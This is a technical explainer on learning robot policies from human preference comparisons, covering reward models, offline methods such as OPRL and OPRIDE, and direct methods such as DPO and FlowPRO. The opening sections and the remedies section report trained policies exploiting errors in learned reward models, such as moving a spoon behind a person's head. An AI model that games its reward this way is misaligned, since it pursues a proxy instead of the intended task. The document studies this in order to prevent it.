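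The feeding robot shows how this happens. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which counts positions behind the mouth as negative, instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two measures agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but a policy that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The held-out clips couldn't reveal the error because they came from the same kind of rollout as the training clips. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

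Missing information can be just as damaging. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of the reward model's inputs in the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without food in its inputs either, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than from the policy's missing inputs. The same could happen with the plug if annotators see force readings and prefer gentle insertions, but the reward model receives only camera images. It could then fit their choices only through something visible, such as the angle of the gripper.

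Tien and colleagues picked these tasks because they show the problem, so the results don't measure how common it is. On a simulated running task whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward went clearly wrong only with the smallest set of labels. The study does show that accuracy above 95% on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee a usable reward.

### What the remedies cost

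The least demanding remedy is to choose the reward model's inputs carefully, which takes no interaction. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the distance to the mouth, which the model needed. For scratching, adding an input that directly indicated a successful scratch sharply improved performance. Supplying such a signal is part of the work of writing a reward by hand, so it gives up some of the convenience of comparisons.

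Collecting more labels on the same kind of rollout is a less reliable solution. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% at feeding, but only from 0% to 1% at scratching. Larger reward networks didn't consistently help either.

Ensembles also need no extra interaction by themselves. Averaging several networks reduces errors that only one of them makes, and disagreement between them can indicate that the policy has reached unfamiliar states. But the networks learn from the same labels, so if no clip shows a spoon behind a head, all five may wrongly give that position a high reward. Using disagreement as a bonus, as REC and UBP2 do, rewards the policy for exploring unfamiliar states, which requires trials on a physical robot.

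Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the labelled clips by training another network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and penalising the policy for it. The policy exploited that network's errors as well, and the results got worse. The researchers expect that other forms of the penalty could work.

Fresh labels on new behaviour address the cause most directly. Once the robot moves the spoon behind somebody's head, an annotator can reject the clip. The Pong result supports spreading labels over training, but a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues is less encouraging. In each round, they took ten rollouts from the latest policy, labelled every pair that included at least one of them, and retrained the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted held-out labels well, but the policy still performed badly. Fresh labels can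 correct the reward model's errors, but someone still has to check whether they have.

The main drawback of repeated rounds of labelling is that the robot has to keep running. Suppose the plug project has ten rounds, each with 100,000 steps of practice and 100 new labels. At seven seconds per answer, the labelling takes just under two hours in total. The practice takes 69.4 hours with resets, the same as a million steps with a hand-written reward. Reusing old rollouts, as PEBBLE does, may reduce the number of steps needed in each round, but old rollouts don't include the newest policy's behaviour.

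Even after the tenth round, the policy has trained on a reward that nobody has checked against its latest behaviour. To check it, an annotator can compare another 100 insertions, which take 83 minutes to record, with insertions from the previous round. If the reward model scores the new insertions higher but the annotator prefers the old ones, the policy has probably learned to exploit the reward model, and the earlier policy is the better one to keep.

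## Learning from logged data without new robot trials

A factory whose plug-inserting arm has run for a year may have thousands of recorded attempts. Offline preference-based learning uses these recordings for both the preference comparisons and the policy training, so the arm needs no new trials until the policy is ready to test. The policy's performance still depends heavily on what the arm did during that year.

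### Replaying old clips

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, called their version of this idea OPAL. In the 2023 journal paper it became OPRL. With the plug arm, it would work like this:

1. Software cuts the logged attempts into short clips and pairs them at random.
2. Several reward networks predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer.
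3. Software picks the pair that splits the networks most evenly. If a fraction p of them favours the left clip, the pair scores p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half the networks favour each side.
4. A person answers, the networks retrain on all the answers so far, and the search for the next pair begins.
5. Once the labels run out, the reward model assigns a reward to every step in the log, including steps that nobody compared.
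6. An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the log with those rewards.

Some later methods, such as the one in *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), learn the policy from logged data and preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

The reward model scores the whole log, so a few labels can be enough to train a good policy. In a small simulated maze, 15 labels produced a policy nearly as good as one trained with the true reward for each of a million logged steps. In a larger maze, 15 labels were too few. Shin and colleagues suspect that comparing paths is poorly suited to teaching a task in which only the destination matters.

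The policy can also learn behaviour that no single recording shows from start to finish. One log contained only trips between random points in an open area. A researcher labelled clips to favour counter-clockwise movement, and the policy learned to circle the area indefinitely by joining pieces of different trips. In another test, the log contained 1,000 random runs of a cart with a hinged pole. The trained policy kept the pole balanced and the cart in view for 111 of 200 steps on average, compared with 23 in the logged runs. The plug arm might combine a fast approach from one run with a gentle push from another, provided both runs pass through similar positions.

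### What the log has to cover

Joining pieces only works if the log contains them. Theorists measure this with a concentrability ratio, which compares the data with a target policy, usually the best one:

C = the largest value of (how often the target policy visits a state-action pair) / (how often the data do)

Suppose the best plug policy spends 10% of its steps wiggling a jammed plug loose, but only 0.1% of the logged steps show this. The ratio is then 100. A log of 200,000 steps would contain 200 steps of wiggling, or 20 seconds at ten steps a second. If the log contained no wiggling, the ratio would be infinite, even if the log covered everything else well.

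More labels can train the reward model to score jams low, but they can't show which movement frees the plug. The offline algorithm has to estimate the value of any movement nobody tried. Some estimates will be too high, and training tends to pick those movements because it favours the action with the highest estimated value. In online learning, the next trial would expose the mistake, but offline it remains until someone tests the policy.

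The standard response is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of anything the data leave uncertain. Suppose the algorithm predicts a return of 3 for a familiar slow insertion, with an uncertainty of 1, and a return of 6 for an untried fast one, with an uncertainty of 5. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 2 and 1, so the policy chooses the slow insertion. If adding fast insertions to the log reduces their uncertainty to 2, the fast one scores 4 and the policy chooses it instead. Pessimism protects the arm from bad guesses but can't supply information that is missing from the log.

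Comparisons can make the coverage problem worse, because each label compares whole rollouts. Suppose a rollout has ten left-or-right decisions, and the target policy always goes left while the logged policy chooses at random with equal odds. If the choices don't affect what happens next, the ratio of target to logged probability is 2 for a single left step but 1,024 for a whole rollout, because only one logged rollout in 1,024 goes left every time. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that good coverage of single steps is not enough, in general, when labels compare whole rollouts. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from this that offline preference-based learning is strictly harder than ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

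That is a worst-case result, and real tasks may be easier. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes newer work that turns one outcome score per rollout into rewards for single steps. How well this works depends on how well the log covers those steps. The newer work uses scores rather than comparisons, so it doesn't overturn the earlier proof. Comparing short clips should also help, since a log is more likely to contain a match for a two-second push than for a whole insertion.

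### Asking about rollouts from a learned model

OPRL can ask only about clips that exist, and many of those show behaviour that no good policy would produce. Sim-OPRL, the method of Pace and colleagues, generates its own clips in a learned model of the world:

1. Several networks learn from the log to predict the next state.
2. For each of several reward networks, a policy trains inside the learned model, with a penalty wherever the prediction networks disagree.
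3. Software runs these policies in the model and picks the two rollouts whose comparison the reward networks disagree about most.
4. A person compares them, the reward networks retrain, and the policies train again.
5. The final policy maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty for uncertainty about the reward and another for uncertainty about the physics.

When choosing which rollouts to ask a person about, the method favors those with uncertain rewards, because the person can resolve that uncertainty. It avoids those with uncertain physics, because a person's opinion of a rollout can't show whether it would really happen. Once the questions are over, the method penalizes policies for both kinds of uncertainty.

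The table shows how many labels each method needed to score within 20 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the best possible policy. The last column shows an online method that could run new rollouts in the true environment.

| Simulated task | OPRL, choosing pairs by disagreement | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
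| Two-legged runner, random log | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treating patients with sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed 23% to 87% fewer labels than OPRL. The online method needed even fewer on four of the five tasks, because it could correct its model of the environment during training. On a physical arm, the additional labels saved by the online method would rarely justify the robot time.

Sim-OPRL depends on the quality of the learned model. For the plug, that model would have to predict contact between tight-fitting parts well enough for an annotator to judge the result. OPRL avoids this difficulty by showing annotators only recorded robot behavior.

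Pace and colleagues also prove a limit on how far each method's policy can fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit for OPRL has this form:

shortfall ≤ C_T / √(logged steps) + C_R / √(labels)

C_T measures how well the log covers the best policy for learning the physics, and C_R does the same for learning the reward. Sim-OPRL removes C_R because its questions come from policies that might be the best. C_T remains in both. Unlimited labels would reduce the second term to zero without changing the first. If C_T were 100 instead of 1, the log would need 10,000 times as many steps to give the same guarantee.

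A poor log also increases the number of labels needed. For Sim-OPRL, that number grows as 1/(target shortfall − shortfall due to the log)². If the target shortfall is 20 points, a log that accounts for 10 of them requires four times as many labels as a perfect log, and one that accounts for 18 requires 100 times as many. If the log accounts for all 20, no number of labels can guarantee the target. A policy might still do better by luck, and Pace and colleagues note that the log's shortfall isn't strictly a lower limit.

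The proofs assume that the networks can represent the true physics and the true reward, and that the candidate policies include the best one. They also assume that rewards are bounded, labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the best-fitting networks, and the log covers the best policy. An annotator who can't see contact force breaks one of these assumptions. The formulas are therefore useful for judging whether labels or recordings are limiting a project, but not for calculating how many labels to buy.

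In experiments on the toy problem, both methods needed fewer labels when the log came from a nearly optimal policy. A log from a perfectly optimal policy was an exception, because it lacked the variety needed to learn a reward. For example, if every recorded insertion is equally good, annotators have no reason to prefer one over another.

### Getting more from each label

Two methods from 2026 try to get more out of the labels in different ways. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose questions that bear on which policy is best, instead of trying to pin down the reward everywhere. Several value networks estimate the long-run return from the states in each clip. For clips A and B and two value networks V₁ and V₂, the software looks for the pair with the highest

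|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

Suppose V₁ gives clip A 8 and clip B 3, while V₂ gives them 4 and 7. The result is |(8 − 3) − (4 − 7)| = 8, and an answer will help to show which network is right. If V₁ gives the clips 8 and 7 while V₂ gives them 4 and 3, the result is 0. The values differ, but both networks score A one point above B, so the comparison can't separate them.

OPRIDE also guards against errors in the learned reward. It lowers the discount factor where the value networks disagree most, which makes the policy rely less on predictions about the distant future. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 3% if the factor is 0.7 at every step.

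Yang and colleagues gave each method ten labels per task. On ten simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, OPRIDE's average normalised score was 65.3, compared with 30.4 for OPRL and 57.0 for the next-best method. On six mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and OPRL 27.1. On the task closest to the plug, inserting a peg from the side, OPRIDE scored 79.0 and OPRL 3.5, one of the largest gaps. OPRL did better at pulling a lever, scoring 63.2 to OPRIDE's 51.8.

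With only ten labels, these policies must learn nearly everything from the log. FB-PbRL, the method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, goes further by doing most of its learning before anyone labels anything.

Two networks learn from the unlabelled log. One describes where an action is likely to lead, and the other describes each state. Multiplying the two descriptions gives an estimate of how often the robot will visit that state, with later visits counting less. The return is the sum, over all states, of these visits multiplied by the state's reward, so a reward function can be summarised as a list of a few hundred numbers. A policy network takes this list as an extra input and learns how to behave for many different lists.

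The labels are then needed only to find the right list of numbers. The software adjusts the list until it resembles the descriptions of preferred clips more closely than those of rejected clips. While the networks stay fixed, this is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. A final stage adjusts the networks as well.

The paper tested FB-PbRL on 16 simulated tasks with 2,000 scripted labels each. On a two-legged walker, FB-PbRL scored an average of 763 out of 1,000, compared with 254 for OPRL. Without its final stage, FB-PbRL averaged 533. Cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10% on four tasks with a four-legged robot.

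A method that learns from logged data can fail on goals that the log covers poorly. In one simulated task, a point had to move to one of four corners, and FB-PbRL scored 927 for the top left corner but 6 for the bottom right. The paper attributes the failure mainly to uneven coverage in the log, and also to the limited information in the labels. Five other methods that received true rewards instead of labels also struggled with the bottom right corner, where the best of them scored 236, compared with a best score of 945 for the top left. This suggests that better labels would not have solved most of the problem.

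### When the reward hardly matters

While looking for tasks on which to test OPRL, Shin and colleagues found that an offline algorithm could often do well without informative rewards. They replaced every reward in 17 D4RL datasets with zero or with the dataset's average. On 12 of the 17, the algorithm trained on the better of these two replacements kept more than 80% of the advantage over a random policy that it had with the true rewards. On one dataset of a one-legged hopping figure, it scored 1,193 with a constant reward and 1,152 with the true reward.

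They explained this by saying that many offline algorithms behave much like imitation. When every reward is zero, the algorithm they used reduces to behavioural cloning, which does well if the log came from an expert. But this can't fully explain the result, because trivial rewards also worked on some logs from poor policies.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, using rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the exact negative of the true reward. On several logs, these policies beat both behavioural cloning and the policy that produced the data, and a few beat policies trained on the true reward.

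The explanation combines the algorithm's pessimism with the way people record data. In the hopper logs, recording stops when the hopper falls over, so long recordings mostly show good hopping. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to states where the data run out, so it steers the policy away from states that led to short recordings, which here means away from falling. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and the helpful pattern in the recordings a positive data bias.

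The same could happen with the plug. If operators stop the arm whenever it presses too hard, the recordings of hard presses will be short, and a pessimistic policy may learn to press gently regardless of the labels. But recordings of quick successes are short too, so if the log stops when the plug seats, the policy could learn to hover instead. In Li and colleagues' manipulation tasks, the data marked success as a state in which the robot could remain forever, so success counted as an unlimited recording. Li and colleagues warn that when data bias works against what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

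Rewards mattered much more when this bias was absent. On a simulated running task where every recording lasted exactly 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Rewards also mattered when several different policies had produced the log, because a policy could stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. A varied log makes a better policy possible but also makes mistakes in the labels more harmful.

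So a high score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence that a preference method works unless a trivial reward does clearly worse. For example, OPRL scored 176% of the true-reward result on an expert log of the running task, but a constant reward also beat the true reward there. For this reason, Shin and colleagues based their main comparisons on the five datasets where trivial rewards failed, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* takes most of its tasks from outside D4RL.

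Yang and colleagues ran the check directly on seven Meta-World tasks. The table shows five of them.

| Task | All rewards zero | Random rewards | Negated true rewards | OPRIDE, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Sweep an object | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |
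| Push a cup of coffee | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |

The labels clearly helped with sweeping and with the coffee cup, but barely helped with the first two tasks. Peg insertion isn't among the seven, but Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards worked well for it on their own log. On Yang and colleagues' log, however, the reward seems to have mattered, since OPRL scored 3.5 with the same offline algorithm as OPRIDE.

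A robotics team can run the same check with some computing and a short test. If a policy trained with every reward set to zero inserts the plug as well as one trained on the labels, the team has no reason to collect more labels of the same kind.

### How much of this involves robots or people

Most of these results come from simulators, with labels calculated from the true reward. The exceptions are small.

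| Method | Where the policy ran | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|
| OPRL | Simulator | Mostly a script; one researcher for the circling task and six people in a pilot study |
| Sim-OPRL | Simulator | Apparently a script |
| OPRIDE | Simulator | Apparently a script |
| FB-PbRL | Simulator | A script for 16 tasks; people for a pen-turning hand and a button-pressing arm |
| PLARE | Simulator and a real arm | The language model Gemini; a script for comparison |

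In OPRL's pilot study, all six participants taught the agent to circle. In the larger maze, an agent trained on human labels scored 122.6, close to the 134.6 achieved with the true reward. These results are encouraging, but behaviour in a maze seen from above is easy to judge.

FB-PbRL scored 70 and 89 on two pen-turning logs with human labels, and pressed the button successfully 71% of the time. The pen results are hard to interpret because more than half of the pen labels contradicted the reward used for scoring, so a policy that followed them faithfully should have scored badly. The recordings themselves may largely explain the scores, as they did in the trivial-reward experiments.

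Luu, Lee and colleagues tested PLARE on a real arm and showed that learning from logged comparisons can work on hardware, though they ran few tests and used a model to label the comparisons. The tasks were lifting a banana and opening a drawer, which don't involve the tight contact that makes inserting a plug difficult.

### Who paid for the log

The small maze needed only 15 answers, but its log contained a million steps, which would take the plug arm 69.4 hours to collect. Recordings that are a by-product of normal production require almost no extra robot time. If a team has to collect them for the project, offline learning only moves the robot time earlier, though that time is easier to plan because an existing, tested controller can do the recording.

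Production logs, like skilled demonstrations, contain few failures to compare or recoveries to copy. If the arm slams a plug once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 61% chance that a log of 5,000 attempts contains no slams. Pessimism should still discourage slamming because it is outside the data, but rare hazards need separate limits.

Fixing missing recoveries often takes less work with a few new recordings than with labels. In the log of 200,000 steps, demonstrating wiggling for another 1,818 steps, or about three minutes, raises its share from 0.1% to 1% and lowers the ratio from 100 to 10. Setting up the jams will take longer, and the demonstrations have to cover different kinds of jam. Methods such as Macuglia and colleagues' BRIDGE also add new rollouts by the policy. Both approaches require the arm to move again, but the team now knows which few minutes of movement it needs.

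## Training a policy directly from preference pairs

Direct methods train a policy on preference pairs without a reward model. They make the policy more likely to take the actions in the preferred clip and less likely to take those in the rejected one. This avoids the risk that the policy will exploit a reward model's mistakes. Training becomes an ordinary prediction problem on a fixed set of pairs and requires no trial and error, whereas learning from a reward model's scores usually takes many rollouts. Someone still has to produce the pairs, and on physical robots this has often meant running the latest policy before each round of training.

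### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known direct method, DPO, for language models. There the "state" is a question and the "action" is a whole answer, but the same derivation works for a robot that picks an action in a given situation. It starts from a common training goal, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from an existing policy:

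maximise E[r(s, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how heavily the goal penalises that difference. The derivation has four steps.

1. The best policy for this goal has an exact formula: π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the plug has reached the socket, and the reference policy is equally likely to push gently or hard. If the gentle push earns 1, the hard push earns 0 and β is 1, the two weights are 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 and 0.5. Z is 1.86, and the best policy pushes gently 73% of the time.
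2. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s). For the gentle push, log(0.73/0.5) is 0.38 and log 1.86 is 0.62, which add up to the original reward of 1.
3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both actions start from the same state, so they share the same Z, and it cancels.
4. Replacing π* with the policy in training and applying the usual cross-entropy loss gives

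loss = −log sigmoid(β [log(π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)) − log(π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s))])

where a⁺ is the preferred action and a⁻ the rejected one.

Each logarithm measures how much training has changed an action's probability from its value under the reference policy, so rare and common actions both start at zero. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, including the reference policy in the loss replaces a separate KL penalty. A smaller β allows the policy to move much further from the reference. To lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.05, training has to shift the odds between the two actions by a factor of 20 if β is 1, and by a factor of about ten trillion if β is 0.1.

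### From single actions to sequences

Step 3 works only if both actions start from the same state. Two clips of the plug arm pass through different states, so their values of Z don't cancel. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) avoids this by changing the assumption about what people judge.

Preference models usually assume that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they compare regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Suppose one 20-step clip shows the arm approaching the socket by the fastest route, and another shows it hovering. If the reward is −0.1 per step and the plug remains unseated in both clips, each totals −2, so the usual model predicts a 50:50 split. The approach has zero regret because it wasted no steps, while the hovering wasted all 20 and has a regret of 2.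 The regret model therefore predicts that people choose the approach 88% of the time.

The paper also tested the two models on a set of human preferences. The regret model described the choices better and led to policies that matched people's aims more closely. But it requires annotators to have some idea of the best behaviour. Someone who has never handled a tight socket, for example, may see careful wiggling as wasted time.

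The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its *advantages*, where the advantage of an action says how good it is compared with acting optimally. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses a known result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant that also rewards the policy for staying random: the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the best policy's probability of taking it. The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the advantages, and nobody has to learn a reward or a value function. Luu and colleagues use a version with a reference policy in PGPG:

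loss = −log sigmoid(α [Σ γᵗ log(π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) / π_ref(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺)) − Σ γᵗ log(π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) / π_ref(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻))])

This is the DPO loss with sums over a clip in place of single actions, and α in place of β. It can train a policy on any labelled log without new rollouts, as PLARE does with Gemini's labels. The policy still depends on the log's coverage.

### When both actions become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can lower it while making both actions rarer. Suppose the log-ratio falls to −2 for the preferred action and −5 for the rejected one. With β at 1, the gap is 3 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05, yet the preferred action is only e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as likely as under the reference policy. If the reference policy pushed gently 30% of the time and hard 30% of the time, the new policy pushes gently 4% of the time and hard 0.2% of the time.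 The other 96% of the time, it takes actions that nobody compared, which could include pushing sideways.

This can happen easily because the two actions in a pair are often similar. A change to the network that makes a hard push less likely tends to make a gentle push less likely too.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls the fault "likelihood underdetermination". It shows that the full DPO loss, averaged over all possible answers, splits into a term that uses the preference labels and a regulariser that doesn't depend on them. Training can therefore apply the regulariser to unlabelled answers too. The paper traces the fault to the usual practice of estimating the loss from sampled pairs alone, and restores the regulariser as a separate term.

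Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, adapted this solution for robots. For each action in the pair, they add

−½ [log sigmoid(r) + log sigmoid(−r)]

to the loss, where r is the action's log-ratio multiplied by β. The term is smallest when r is zero and grows equally in both directions. The table shows its effect with β at 1.

| Preferred log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | DPO loss | Two regulariser terms | Total |
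|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| −2 | −5 | 0.05 | 3.63 | 3.68 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| 0.76 | −0.76 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 1.73 |

Letting both log-ratios fall now raises the total from 2.08 to 3.68. The total is much lower for the same gap of 3 if the preferred action becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The lowest possible total is 1.73, in the last row, where the preferred action is about twice as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected one about half as likely.

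The original regulariser also has a term for all the actions outside the pair. Wu and colleagues drop this term because it is constant when actions are continuous, as they are for robots. Any two exact actions then have zero probability, so the total probability of all the others is always 1.

### FlowPRO on a two-armed robot

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two VLAs, π0 and its successor π0.5. They first trained each one to imitate between 298 and 773 demonstrations per task. They then ran three rounds of preference training, with new pairs in every round:

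1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy while an operator watches.
2. When the operator sees a mistake or a danger, they stop the robot and it rewinds to a point just before the trouble began. The operator chooses how far back to go. The software saves the stretch of motion that went wrong as the rejected half of a pair.
3. The operator's headset displays the camera image from that earlier moment, and they put the objects back where they were.
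4. The operator steers the arms through the correct motion, which becomes the preferred half.

Both halves start from the same state, as DPO requires, but separate immediately, so the software builds a preferred action for states along the failed path. It draws a smooth curve from the failed path to the corrected one within a one-second chunk of 50 actions. It skips starting points in the last second before the operator stepped in, because a curve from there might run into the socket. Wu and colleagues saw no failures they could attribute to these artificial motions.

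For states on the corrected path and for the original demonstrations, the software enters the same action as both preferred and rejected. The contrastive part of the loss then cancels, leaving the regulariser and a third term, an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred action. This lets one formula handle both corrections and demonstrations. At least 70% of every training batch comes from the newest pairs.

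Flow-matching policies such as π0 pose another difficulty. They start from random numbers and move them step by step towards an action, without ever calculating the action's probability. Wu and colleagues use the network's prediction error as a substitute. They mix a recorded action with noise and measure how well the network predicts the way back. A small error suggests that the policy would readily produce that action, so the log-ratio becomes

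r = (β/2) × (error of the reference policy − error of the current policy)

They set β to 3.5. If the error on a correction falls from 0.3 to 0.1, r is 0.35.

The four tasks were packing two cosmetics containers into a holder, capping a pen in mid-air, plugging a USB lamp into a power strip held by the other arm, and unzipping a pencil case, putting a pen in it and zipping it shut. The table shows success after three rounds, starting from π0.5.

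| Training method | Cosmetics | Pen cap | USB | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 86% | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| DAgger with FlowPRO's batches | 93% | 92% | 89% | 87% |
| Advantage conditioning | 92% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Whole-trajectory preferences | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| FlowPRO | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |

FlowPRO also finished fastest on every task. It still led when training started from π0, beating the best alternative by two to five points. Much of the improvement over plain DAgger came from showing the policy the newest corrections more often, which requires no preference loss. But DAgger with this change still failed about 10% of the time on average, compared with 3.5% for FlowPRO with the same budget for corrections, so using the failed half of each pair seems to have helped.

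The advantage-conditioning baseline is adapted from RECAP, the procedure used to train π*0.6, which tags each action as positive or negative. Wu and colleagues left out RECAP's value function and took the tags directly from their preference pairs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how RECAP would perform with its own data and all its components.

### What each part of the loss contributes

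Wu and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They did this only for the cosmetics task, after one round with 40 pairs. "New positions" are areas where the objects never started during the initial imitation training.

| Loss | Success from familiar positions | Success from new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowPRO loss | 94% | 91% |
| Without imitation | 88% | 81% |
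| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and imitation, no regulariser | 87% | 70% |
| DPO only | 13% | 5% |

Plain DPO ruined the policy in the way the worked example suggests. The gap between preferred and rejected actions stayed positive throughout training, but r for the preferred actions fell to around −100. Adding imitation kept the preferred actions likely, but r for the rejected ones still fell without limit. The resulting policy did no better than imitation alone.

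Each figure apparently comes from 100 runs, so the difference between 94% and 90% could be chance. The 16-point difference in runs from new positions is much less likely to be. It makes sense that failures help most there, because the demonstrations contain little about what to avoid in unfamiliar places.

### How much robot time FlowPRO used

Using FlowPRO as described requires running a robot between rounds of training, although Wu and colleagues call the method reward-free and fully offline. It uses no reward function, and each round trains on a fixed set of recordings, but the robot has to run the newest policy to produce the next set. The project collects new data three times.

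The three rounds produced between 90 and 161 pairs per task, or 487 in total. The paper doesn't report how many attempts this took, but each pair probably took more attempts as the policy improved. Suppose a plug-inserting policy fails 30% of the time before the first round, 15% before the second and 8% before the third, and each failure yields one pair. Collecting 30 pairs per round then takes 100, 200 and 375 attempts. At 20 seconds per attempt and 30 seconds per reset, the three rounds take 9.4 hours, not counting the corrections themselves, and the third round accounts for more than half of that time.

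Testing used far more rollouts than training. According to the main text, each success rate comes from three training runs, with 100 real rollouts each. Five methods, two starting policies and four tasks make 40 success rates, or 12,000 rollouts. Based on average completion times, these took about 109 hours of robot motion, and 30-second resets would add another 100 hours.

An appendix contradicts this, since its significance tests are based on 100 rollouts per success rate, which would make the total 4,000. Either way, the two-point lead on the USB task could be chance, but FlowPRO came first in all eight combinations of task and starting policy, which is unlikely to be luck.

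### Where other methods get their pairs

*GRAPE* (2024) was an earlier attempt to apply DPO to a VLA, the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA. The policy generates its own rollouts, and software ranks them using cost functions and picks the pairs. No annotator has to label the pairs, but a person or program still has to write the cost functions, which involves some of the same work as designing a reward. The tests include simulated and physical robots.

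GRAPE compares whole trajectories by adding up the log-ratios of all their steps. Wu and colleagues argue that this weakens the training signal from each step, and the mathematics supports them. In a DPO-type loss, the gap between the two trajectories' sums sets the weight of every adjustment, which is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. If harmless differences in how the arm approaches the socket already produce a gap of 3, training hardly corrects the push that went wrong. In the FlowPRO comparison, the whole-trajectory method, which combined GRAPE's sums with FlowPRO's loss, scored three to seven points below FlowPRO.

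Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, drop the pairwise loss as well as the reward model. In each round the robot produces a batch of rollouts, and the user selects the ones they like best. The software trains the policy in two modes, one on the selected rollouts and one on all successful rollouts so far. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

output = general + w × (preferred − general)

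As a simplified example, suppose the general mode lifts a cube 11 cm and the preferred mode lifts it 12 cm. With w = 5, as in the experiments, the robot would lift it 16 cm, higher than in any rollout it trained on, and the next batch of rollouts would start from this behavior.

On a real arm that moved a cube onto a plate, PrefPI raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm in three rounds of 50 rollouts. In a separate run, five rounds of 30 rollouts cut the average completion time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. With 30-second resets, the second run's 150 rollouts would take just under two hours. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds, but the policy first needed 100 demonstrations because π0.5 could not do the task without them. The preferences followed measurable quantities such as height and speed, which an engineer could easily have written as a reward, so the experiments don't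 show how well PrefPI learns preferences that are hard to measure.

In simulation, stronger steering often made the policy less reliable, and on one task success fell to about 30%. Rho and colleagues suspected that the starting policy had too little variety, and tested this with two sets of bowl-lifting demonstrations, both averaging 15 cm. PrefPI reached about 24 cm with over 85% success after training on heights from 12.5 to 17.5 cm, but only 20 cm with about 50% success after training on heights from 14 to 16 cm.

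Both examples in a pair can also be human demonstrations. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) taught real robot arms to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts in three styles each. They used 60 demonstrations of the style they wanted as the preferred examples, some recorded by taking over from a running policy, and 60 demonstrations of another style as the rejected ones. A team that has already recorded several ways of doing a task can reuse those recordings as preference pairs without more robot time.

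DPO did no better than imitation in this study, averaging 0.55 out of 1 over the nine tasks, compared with 0.56 for a policy that imitated only the preferred demonstrations. Moletta and colleagues' own method, RKO, averaged 0.69 and beat imitation on all nine. RKO needs only a good or bad label for each example, not pairs, and gives more weight to good and bad examples that look alike. Each score comes from ten runs that varied widely, so the ranking of the methods on any one task is uncertain.

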